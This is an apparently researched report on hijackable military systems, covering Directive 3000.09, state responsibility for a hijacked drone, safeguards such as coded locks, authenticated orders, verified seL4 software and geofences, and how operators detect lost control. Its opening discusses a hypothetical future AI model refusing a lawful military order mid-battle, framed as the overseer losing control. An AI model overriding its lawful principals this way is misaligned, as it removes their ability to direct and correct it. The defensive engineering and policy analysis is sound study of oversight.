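If Reuters' account is accurate, Ukrainian units lost control when their link failed during the attack in Kherson. The Crimea case is less clear because SpaceX refused to extend a service but did not withdraw one. After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon could still direct and stop the Claude models it already had, and it then chose to remove them. But if a future model refused a lawful order during a battle, the Pentagon would lose control in the way Michael feared.

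A refusal can also protect the public from its own government, as the army units' refusal did in Moscow in 1991. A company that won't help with mass surveillance could do something similar. But voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and the one who refused Ukraine in 2022 overruled an elected government that was defending its own territory.

A company's refusal is also a weak safeguard if its competitors accept the terms it rejected. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Congress could provide a stronger safeguard by banning particular uses. "Any lawful use" would then exclude them, whichever company supplied the model.

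## What do law and military rules require when a weapon can be hijacked?

A contract that allows "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law and the military's own rules. For American weapons that can pick targets, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It is an internal policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

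### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate a weapon. It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander who switches an air-defence battery to automatic during a missile attack may already have exercised enough judgement. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revised directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

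The directive is stricter about unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions off.

Designers must protect a weapon against tampering and cyberattack to a degree that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The 2012 version referred to losing control of the system to unauthorised parties. The new wording is broader because it also covers intruders who feed a radar false data without taking control of it. Testers must consider what an adaptive enemy might do and test again when the software changes.

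The directive counts cyberattacks, infiltrated suppliers and false signals among the causes of failure, but it requires officials only to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need this approval. The exemption probably covers the Patriot's automatic mode, which fired on a friendly jet in 2003, although the design and testing rules still apply to it. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

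The directive excludes autonomous cyber weapons, so it would not govern the self-copying agents the US Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE. It also excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or missile, although the software commanding it increasingly makes the decision to strike. The paper proposes that the directive cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would close a gap, since an intruder in the commanding software could misdirect many drones at once. But it would also bring far more software under the directive, which could slow the rapid fielding Hegseth wants.

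### What changed in 2026

President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the 2023 text is the latest version known to be public.

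The president's order requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the fear behind the Anthropic dispute and covers many kinds of sabotage. It is less clear whether the rule covers an attacker who sends the system orders or false data without modifying it.

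The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April without a public announcement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries an account by Bloomberg reporters who read the revised text. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate actions at present. It adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The chapter and the official's statement can both be true, since the chapter describes future systems, but monitoring an action started by AI involves much weaker human judgement than starting it oneself.

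### Who checks that projects follow the rules?

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials on four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six responsible-AI tenets, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Without monitoring, model drift or tampering could go unnoticed.

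GAO's result shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten GAO picked were at an early stage. Even if GAO had picked them at random, finding the problem in four of the ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about one in eight to three in four.

The findings on staffing are firmer. The division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). As of April 2026, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI.

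Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described the tenets as a memo, not a department instruction. But Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that same unfinished plan, so a project can comply with the directive on paper even though nobody has worked out what some of it means in practice.

The directive also relies on DOT&E to approve test plans and judge whether major weapons have met its standards. Hegseth has halved that office's staff and issued a memorandum in November 2025 that calls for less test oversight, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). The testing rules were the part of the directive most likely to expose a weapon that outsiders could take over. Supporters of faster procurement still have a reasonable complaint, since GAO found that major weapon programmes expect to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capabilities.

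### Britain's rules

Britain said in its 2022 air power doctrine that it had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop them, as Lundgren and Wood note. British policy that year also called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is about as flexible as the American wording. A remotely piloted drone satisfies both statements even if it is poorly protected against hijacking.

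Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war. Article 36 requires each party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the treaty, so Article 36 does not bind it, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

### International promises about military AI

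The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. These states say they will test military AI, have senior officials oversee dangerous uses, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An early draft also called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

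Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. This was the first time China had joined the United States in such a statement. The statement covers only the decision, so a president who ordered a launch because an attacker had put false missiles on a warning screen would still be complying with it.

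A year later Mexico sponsored a resolution on the risks of AI in NC3, and a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia, which have by far the most nuclear weapons, voted against it. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations.

Diplomats have also spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its parties agreed on a set of guiding principles. Under one of them, countries developing such weapons should consider "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". This is the only one of these international texts that addresses hijacking directly, and it only recommends that states consider it.

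The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. They instead gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN vote the month before.

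Nakamitsu's view has some support. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. But a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover hijacked ones. The experts' definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, concerns weapons that can attack "without intervention by a human being operating the system", whereas a stolen drone that hackers steer to its target has human operators.

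| Commitment | Binding? | Can other states verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons reviews under Additional Protocol I | Yes, for its parties | Barely, because few states publish their reviews |
| Principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | No | No |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | No | No |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | No | No |
| UN resolution on AI in NC3, 2025 | No | No |
| Geneva mandate, 2026 | Only a political commitment to continue work | Yes, since the talks have a schedule |

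The promises would be hard to verify even if they were binding. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but no nuclear state would let a rival inspect the software that carries its launch orders. Even an inspector who saw it could not be sure the state would use the same version the next day. For now, the main effect of the promises is that a government would be embarrassed to admit breaking them.

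### The case of the hijacked drone

Suppose State A flies armed, remotely piloted drones along its border with State B. Neither state is at war. One night, hackers take over a drone, fly it into B and fire at a market, killing 30 people. State C's intelligence service has given the hackers money. B wants to know who is responsible and whom it may strike.

Two texts offer the most guidance, although neither is a treaty. The first is the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published in 2001. Courts often treat them as a statement of customary law, which binds all states. The second is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which scholars invited by NATO's cyber defence centre set out how they think existing law applies to cyber operations.

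**Attribution.** Under the Commission's articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The drone belongs to A, but the hackers decided to attack. If one of A's pilots had fired at the market against orders, A would be responsible, because a state is responsible for what its officials do even when they exceed their authority. None of the articles makes a state responsible for what strangers do with equipment they steal from it.

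A may still struggle to convince anyone. The Tallinn experts note that the use of tanks or warships was once almost irrefutable evidence that their owner was acting, because outsiders so rarely got control of them. They warn against assuming the same about government computers, which outsiders do take over. A remotely piloted drone is both a weapon and a networked computer, so both lines of reasoning apply to it.

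Whether C is responsible depends on its relationship with the hackers.

| The hackers' relationship with C | Is C responsible for the attack? |
|---|---|
| They are officers of C's military or intelligence service | Yes, even if they exceeded their orders |
| C instructed them to carry out this attack | Yes |
| C funds them and helps with general planning, but did not direct this attack | Disputed |
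| C praised the attack afterwards | Only if C adopted it as its own |

Two international courts have set different tests for when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group it supports. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Contra rebels it had armed and trained in Nicaragua, because nobody had shown that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Tadić case that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. The International Court rejected this looser test for state responsibility in 2007, and the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations also uses the stricter one.

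Antonio Cassese, who was a judge in the Tadić case, argued that the strict test lets states escape responsibility by working through armed groups. Marko Milanović, a scholar of state responsibility, has defended it, arguing that a state should answer for its own conduct, not for everything its clients do. The disagreement may not matter in the drone case, because even the Yugoslav tribunal required proof of specific instructions when the people involved did not form an organised, military-like group, and many hacker gangs are not organised that way. C would still answer for its own help, since the 1986 judgment found that arming and training the rebels was itself unlawful.

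**A's duty of diligence.** In 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and failed to warn the ships, even though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. Similarly, once A knows that it has lost control of the drone, it must do what it can to stop the drone and should warn B immediately.

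It is less clear what A owed B before that night. The Tallinn experts accepted a duty to stop harmful cyber operations that a state knows or should know about, but rejected a general duty to take preventive measures. Russell Buchan, a British international lawyer, argues that states must prevent such harm, as they must for other dangers that cross borders. Some governments, including Israel's, doubt that the due diligence rule is binding for cyber operations, while France and Germany accept it.

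B has a better argument than most victims of hacking because A put a missile on a drone that others could hijack and flew it near B's border. A report from A's own red team would strengthen B's claim that A knew the danger. That could discourage A from testing its drones, but courts can reduce this effect by holding states responsible for dangers they should have known about.

**Weapons review.** If A is a party to the treaty, Article 36 probably required it to review the drone before buying it. According to the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty, reviewers consider a weapon's normal expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse. A remotely piloted drone that fires accurately at military targets would pass. Lawyers could argue that hijacking is part of a drone's expected use if anyone with modest skills can redirect it. That argument is reasonable for a drone whose command link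 has no authentication, but weak for one that only a major intelligence service could hijack.

Fast legal reviews make it easier to miss the risk that a weapon could be hijacked. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon called for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to be completed generally within 10 days of lawyers receiving the necessary information. Lawyers can judge in 10 days whether a type of warhead is legal, but they would need test results to know how easily someone could take over the weapon.

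**Precautions in attack.** In an armed conflict, people planning an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons that limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if they learn that the target is civilian. These rules hardly apply to A's officers, because they did not plan this attack and A was not at war. If A had been using the drone in a war, B could point to the broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. A commander who sent a drone over a city knowing that the enemy had been hijacking drones would be in a much weaker legal position than one who had no warning.

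The hackers deliberately fired at a market. If C's armed forces or a group acting for C carried out the strike, it probably began an armed conflict between C and B, and the attack would be a war crime. If the hackers acted alone, B could prosecute them for murder.

State B may shoot down the drone over its own territory, whoever is steering it. Striking another state is much harder to justify. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the response must be necessary and proportionate. Killing 30 people with a missile would probably count as an armed attack, whether the attacker used their own weapon or a hijacked one.

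If C sent the hackers, B may use force against C to stop further attacks, but not to punish it. If C did not send them, B might want to attack the hackers on C's territory. The United States and several other states claim a right to do this when the territorial state is unwilling or unable to stop an armed group. Most of the Tallinn experts accepted self-defence against such groups, but a minority disagreed, and the International Court's opinions in 2004 and 2005 gave it little support.

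B may be angriest at A, whose markings are on the wreckage. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that an operation can be an armed attack even if the state behind it did not intend the harm, but A was not behind this one. Striking A is also unnecessary if A has regained control of its drones or grounded them. The case is harder if more hijacked drones are on their way and A cannot stop them. B could then argue that it had to destroy the control station to save lives, but A would see an attack on its soil by a country it had not deliberately harmed.

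Proving that a drone was hijacked may be hard because the states involved hold different evidence. If state A's drone strikes state B and A blames hackers in state C, A has the drone's logs and the control station, B has the wreckage, and C may have the only people who know who gave the order. A also has a motive to blame hackers for its own mistake. When an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own inquiry instead.

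A chain of likely conclusions can lead to an unlikely one. Suppose B's analysts are 80% sure that hackers took control of the drone. If hackers did, the analysts are 70% sure which group it was, and if it was that group, they are 60% sure that C ordered the attack. The chance that C ordered it through that group is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%. An impatient government might still strike C because each step is more likely than not.

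Courts expect stronger evidence than that. In 2003 the International Court of Justice considered American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, which the United States had justified partly by the mining of one of its warships. The court found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and did not accept the justification. In the earlier Corfu case, it had let Britain rely on inferences because Albania controlled the territory where the evidence was. State B could ask for the same allowance, but judges usually rule years after the event, while a government deciding whether to strike may have only hours. The Tallinn experts would ask whether the government's conclusion was reasonable given the information it had at the time, and they found no general duty to publish the evidence.

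A state can compensate victims before anyone settles who was to blame. In 1996, without admitting legal liability, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

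## How can systems be built so that a break-in does not give command?

State A would have had little to explain if its drone had ignored the hackers' orders, or had been unable to leave A's airspace no matter who was steering it. Designers should expect that someone will eventually break into a weapon's computers, but they can limit what the intruder gains by putting a separate obstacle at each step of command and control. An intruder who controls one step then still can't control the next. Each obstacle also makes the weapon a little harder for its owner to use.

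| Safeguard | Where in the chain it works | What it costs the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | The weapon itself | The weapon is useless if the code doesn't arrive |
| Two-person rule | The people who carry out an order | Nobody can act alone in an emergency |
| Authenticated orders | The link that carries orders | A genuine order fails if the sender has lost the key |
| Separate networks and one-way links | The connections between computers | Data and updates arrive more slowly |
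| Zero trust | Accounts and computers at headquarters | Staff must keep proving who they are |
| Limits on area, time and targets | The weapon's own software | The weapon may refuse a real target |

### Coded locks and the two-person rule

The strictest safeguards are on nuclear weapons. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied forces operated some of the aircraft and missiles meant to carry them. The lock, called a permissive action link, keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by a higher headquarters. Intruders who controlled every computer between that headquarters and the weapon would still need the code.

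Later versions of the lock disable the weapon after a few failed attempts. A thief with ten guesses at a six-digit code has one chance in 100,000 of getting it right. But a saboteur who can reach the lock could use up the attempts to disable the weapon.

Commanders may also weaken a lock that they think will delay them. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years Strategic Air Command kept the code that unlocked Minuteman launches set to eight zeros. The Air Force denied it. Britain's missile submarines can fire without a code from London, because an attack on London might kill everyone who could send it.

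Under the two-person rule, nobody may work alone on an American nuclear weapon, and each person must be able to recognise a wrong step by the other. To launch a Minuteman, two officers turn switches that are too far apart for one person to reach, and a second launch centre normally has to send a matching command. Requiring two people protects well against a traitor but much less against a convincing forged order, because both officers read the same message. It also fails if both approvals pass through one computer that an intruder controls.

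### Orders that rest on mathematics

A launcher that checks the code on every order relies on cryptography, and nobody has proved that the cryptography in common use is unbreakable. Experts trust a method after other experts have spent years trying and failing to break it, and AI models are now used in these attempts too.

HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which a battery can use to check that a software update is genuine. Its designers had submitted it to NIST, the American standards institute, which was looking for signatures that could withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher guiding it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

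The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering the secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, which is about 67 million times less. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, and no working system used HAWK. Doubling the key size would have restored the original strength but removed much of the method's appeal, so the designers withdrew it. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, considers this proof that NIST's evaluation works.

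He is right about a candidate that nobody had deployed, but a weapon may stay in service for 30 years, and its owner can't withdraw a method as easily once thousands of launchers depend on it. In the same project, Mythos made the best attack on a 7-round version of AES, the most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. The full cipher has 10 rounds, and the attack needs an impossibly large number of messages, so AES itself is safe from it.

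Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public or affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the replacements designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies are nevertheless moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

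Militaries can build weapons whose cryptographic methods are replaceable, but they have to replace a method before it fails. A launcher checks the signature on a replacement before accepting it, so attackers who could already forge signatures could send a replacement of their own.

### Separate networks and the intruder already inside

Encryption doesn't help if an intruder can reach the battery by another route, so owners also restrict which computers connect to each other. The strictest connection is a one-way link, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other, so no software flaw can make it carry data backwards. A battery could send its radar picture to headquarters over such a link without giving anyone there a way into the battery.

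The battery still needs an incoming channel for orders. Designers can restrict that channel to a few kinds of short message, with no files or programs. Software updates are harder to restrict, because owners periodically connect many supposedly isolated systems to install them (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). A one-way link into the battery would not solve this, because it would still deliver malicious updates.

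Zero-trust security assumes that an intruder is already on the network. Each system checks who is asking, from which device, and whether that person needs the data, instead of trusting everyone who has got past the outer defences. Owners also divide the network into small segments and encrypt the data that moves between them. If attackers steal a supply clerk's password, they can read the list of spare parts but can't open the terminal that sends orders to the launchers.

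DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal 2022, reports that the Pentagon's testers saw benefits even from partial adoption of zero trust when trained defenders were running the network. They had not yet seen a complete version anywhere. They also warned that zero trust protects ordinary computer networks but does not cover attacks that arrive by radio or target the data lines inside aircraft, ships and vehicles. It therefore gives a weapons battery less protection than a headquarters.

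### Limits built into the weapon

Builders can limit what a weapon will do even if an intruder gets past every other defence and takes command of it. One such limit is a geofence, which is software that keeps a vehicle inside a set area and overrides any order to leave. With a working geofence, the hackers could have crashed State A's drone on A's own territory but could not have flown it to the market.

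A geofence works only if the drone can locate itself accurately. If it relies on satellite signals, an attacker can fake them. Drones can also estimate their position from their own movements, using motion sensors that outsiders can't reach by radio, but the estimate from a good system of this kind drifts by about a nautical mile an hour. After three hours the drone could be nearly 6 kilometres from its estimated position, so A would have to draw the fence at least that far from the border and give up watching the strip in between.

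Time limits are easier to enforce. A 1996 amendment to the treaty on conventional weapons requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. These mines shut down without an outside order, so an attacker has no order to block or forge.

Limits on targets are the hardest to set. The battery's designers could allow automatic fire only at objects moving several times faster than an airliner. An intruder could then not make the battery shoot down a passenger jet by faking an order or a radar track at airliner speed. But cruise missiles fly at about the same speed as airliners, so the battery would not fire at them either unless the crew stepped in. All such limits have to be stored where intruders can't change them, for example on a separate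 computer that accepts changes only from someone standing next to it.

### Proving that software works

Each of these safeguards is software or depends on it, and software has flaws. Testers can find some of these flaws, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. In formal verification, engineers write an exact description of what a program must do and then prove mathematically that the program does it for every input. A computer checks the proof.

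DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the idea on military vehicles in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The programme assumed that attackers had no physical access to a vehicle but knew everything about it, including all its source code. Researchers worked on a small quadcopter drone and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

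A professional red team attacked the quadcopter and the helicopter before the researchers changed either one. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and took over its controls. The helicopter took less than an hour to compromise, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues.

According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new software could not misuse its memory, which removes one of the most common ways of breaking into a program. They also proved that the drone would discard any message that was malformed or lacked authentication, and that it would eventually act on any valid message that reached it. These last two proofs are a small version of the always/never requirement. The red team had six weeks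 and access to the source code and design documents, but did not break in.

In the next round, the researchers added ordinary, unverified camera software to the drone's main computer. They isolated it from the flight functions with seL4, a small operating-system core that other researchers had already proved correct, and gave the red team full administrator control of the camera software. The attackers destroyed the camera program during flight, but the drone flew on normally. DARPA later repeated the experiment on the helicopter with two test pilots aboard, and the attackers again failed to get out of the camera's section.

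The last round covered attacks that authentication can't stop. Engineers plugged a compromised maintenance device into the helicopter and fitted a camera with malicious software already installed. The camera software tried to change the flight plan and send the helicopter into forbidden airspace. A verified geofence, which the seL4 core protected from tampering, kept the helicopter inside its permitted zone.

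### What the proofs assumed

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards worked on HACMS as DARPA managers and had an interest in its success, but that interest does not easily explain why the red team failed after succeeding easily at the start. Doubts remain because the proofs assumed that the hardware was correct and covered only the parts the researchers had rebuilt. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system that nobody had verified, which the researchers accepted because the verified computer stood between it and the outside world.

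The proofs also did not cover jamming, since a drone can't act on an order that never arrives. Nor did they cover stolen identities. Cofer and colleagues reasoned that a military user must be free to order anything, even a crash, so the drone had to treat every properly authorised command as legitimate. If an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity, they write, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". A verified drone would obey such an attacker, though a geofence would limit the damage.

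Verified software can still fail in the parts its proof doesn't cover. Fisher and colleagues describe CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) with a proof of correctness. Researchers who tested it on random programs found errors in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware. In its verified middle section, they found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler they tested.

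Proofs also take a lot of work. The seL4 core has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Writing the code took two person-years and proving it took 11. At that rate, proving the 87,000 lines that originally ran the helicopter's mission computer would take about 96 person-years. Engineers therefore prove the small part on which everything else depends and isolate the rest.

### From two aircraft to whole fleets

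Progress since HACMS has been slow. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) describes later successes as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed". In a DARPA test, a red team broke into a light off-road vehicle that the Army had protected, the MRZR, but could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. The paper also cites a DARPA estimate that wide use could eliminate 80% to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. DARPA paid for the tools, and its estimate counts flaws, so it is little guide to the risk from attackers who log in with a stolen password.

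DARPA is paying for larger trials with each of the armed services. *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months on equipment already in use, which will measure the time, money and expertise the work requires. The Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). In smaller 18-month projects, a red team will attack a system before and after the work. These tests should give much better evidence than HACMS could of what the method achieves on ordinary equipment.

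Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its software for controlling several surveillance drones on top of seL4 without modifying it, though only in a simulation that included real hardware. Talks at the seL4 Summit (2026) covered products that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has helped to build on seL4, satellite software, and a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers can throw into a building. Researchers at the summit were still working to prove that programs can't leak secrets to each other through the timing of their actions. Another speaker, Anjana Rajan, warned that every component may behave exactly as proved "while the system as a whole remains unpredictable".

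AI may reduce the cost of these proofs. A computer checks every step, so a proof can be trusted even if an unreliable AI model wrote it. People still have to decide what to prove, and a valid proof doesn't help if it rests on the wrong description of what the system should do. Collins Aerospace (2026) suggests using language models to write descriptions that people can inspect more easily than code. The British research-funding agency ARIA (2026) wants to respond to the large number of flaws that AI is finding by using proofs to eliminate whole classes of flaw, instead of repairing them one at a time. However, Cofer (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Defense and Aerospace Systems*, says that barriers remain in defence companies, even though large technology companies already use these methods at scale.

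Engineers can't yet prove much about how the AI models inside weapons behave. Nobody can write an exact description of what a missile looks like on radar, for example, so engineers can't prove that a model will recognise one. They can still verify that the software around the model will stop the weapon from firing outside its permitted area or after its time limit, even if the model is deceived.

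### When the link goes silent

Even verified software needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with its operator. HACMS's drones took the fail-safe approach, following a set routine when the radio link failed. An attacker can trigger such a routine by jamming the link. If the Iranian engineer's account is true, the capture of the American drone began this way.

The best-known fail-deadly design is Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in 1985 and that Western writers often call Dead Hand. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles would kill them before they could order retaliation. According to people who worked on it, Perimeter stayed dormant until the General Staff switched it on in a crisis. It then checked sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and tested its connection to the General Staff. If it detected explosions and the connection was dead, authority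 to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. The Soviets considered and rejected a version without the officers.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made accidental war less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that the country could retaliate even if he died. The argument is good if the leader trusts the system. But Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an American president who believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation.

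Cutting Perimeter's communications alone would not have caused a launch. An attacker would also have needed a crisis in which the General Staff had switched the system on, false readings from several kinds of sensor, and officers who believed them. Preventing retaliation was easier, because an attacker only had to make the connection to the General Staff appear to be working. Fail-deadly designs can therefore also fail to retaliate when they are meant to.

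If the battery near the border loses contact with headquarters, it needs a fallback between ceasing fire and firing freely. Its rules could let the crew keep shooting at ballistic missiles, which they can recognise by speed, but forbid them to fire at anything that might be an airliner. An attacker who cut the link would then only partly weaken the defence.

### The stop command

A ministry may want a way to shut a weapon down remotely after a takeover, but anyone who can send the shutdown command can also use it against the ministry. In August 2023 unauthorised radio signals halted about 20 trains in north-western Poland. Polish trains stop on receiving a particular emergency radio signal, which carried no authentication. The brakes worked as designed, and nobody was hurt.

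A remote stop command is worth having only if it prevents more loss than its misuse causes. As an invented example, suppose a weapon has a 1% chance of being hijacked each year, and a hijacking would cause a loss of 100 units, whether in lives or money. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100, or 1 unit a year. A remote stop that works in 80% of hijackings would reduce this by 0.8 units a year. But an attacker could also misuse the stop to turn the weapon off when its owner needs it. If that would cause a loss of 20 units and has a 4% chance of happening each year, the expected loss from misuse is 0.04 × 20, or 0.8 units a year, which cancels the benefit. If the chance of misuse is above 4%, the ministry would be better off without the command.

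The result depends heavily on how the ministry builds the command and when an enemy uses it.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Stop works in | Cost of one misuse | Benefit gone when yearly misuse reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic stop command | 80% of hijackings | 20 | 4% |
| Stop uses the same link that the hijackers control | 20% | 20 | 1% |
| Enemy uses the stop during an air raid | 80% | 100 | 0.8% |
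| Stop lapses after ten minutes unless headquarters renews it | 60% | 2 | 30% |

An enemy with access to the stop command for air-defence batteries would save it for an air raid, when it would do the most damage. The damage would be worse if one command stopped every battery in the country. A ministry can reduce the danger by giving each battery its own stop key, sending the command over a separate link and requiring two people to approve it.

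A stop that lapses unless renewed does best in the table because misusing it does less harm. It works less often because headquarters would have to keep renewing it throughout a real hijacking, and hijackers might block a renewal. Its advantage would shrink if an enemy could also keep renewing it.

Because its crew is on site, the battery can use a simpler safeguard, a switch in the cabin that physically cuts power to the launchers. A remote attacker cannot operate this switch, and the crew can turn the power back on. A drone in flight has no crew on board, so its owner must choose between a remote stop and relying on the drone's built-in limits.

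## How would a state notice that it had lost control, and how could it regain it?

The power switch in the battery's cabin helps only if the crew knows that something is wrong. If a drone stops answering, it may have broken down, flown into jamming or come under someone else's control, and its operators see the same blank screen in each case. Deception is even harder to detect, because the system's screens look normal.

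### Fault, jamming or hijack

To tell these cases apart, operators need information that does not come through the drone's own link.

| Sign | Fault | Jamming | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path on a separate radar | Falls, glides or drifts | Follows its programmed routine for a lost link | Heads somewhere the routine doesn't explain |
| Radio receivers nearby | Nothing unusual | Strong noise on the drone's frequencies | Perhaps a second transmitter sending orders |
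| Other drones in the area | Usually unaffected | Lose their links too | Usually unaffected, unless hijackers took them as well |
| Log recovered from the drone | Errors before the silence | A lost link and no new orders | Orders that headquarters never sent |

Any one of these signs can mislead. Jamming can also push a drone off its route by blocking satellite navigation. The drone boat that capsized its towboat in California would have looked hijacked from the shore, although it was following its own software. If hijackers control the headquarters computer, the drone may never go silent, and its log would show orders that really did come from headquarters. Operators would then have to compare the log with a separate record of the orders they had sent.

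The commander may also have very little time to decide. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour, 30 kilometres from the border, reaches it in nine minutes. Nobody can recover its log in that time, so the commander has to rely on the radar, the receivers and the other drones. Shooting it down may destroy a drone that was only jammed, but that loss is small compared with the harm from a missile fired at a market.

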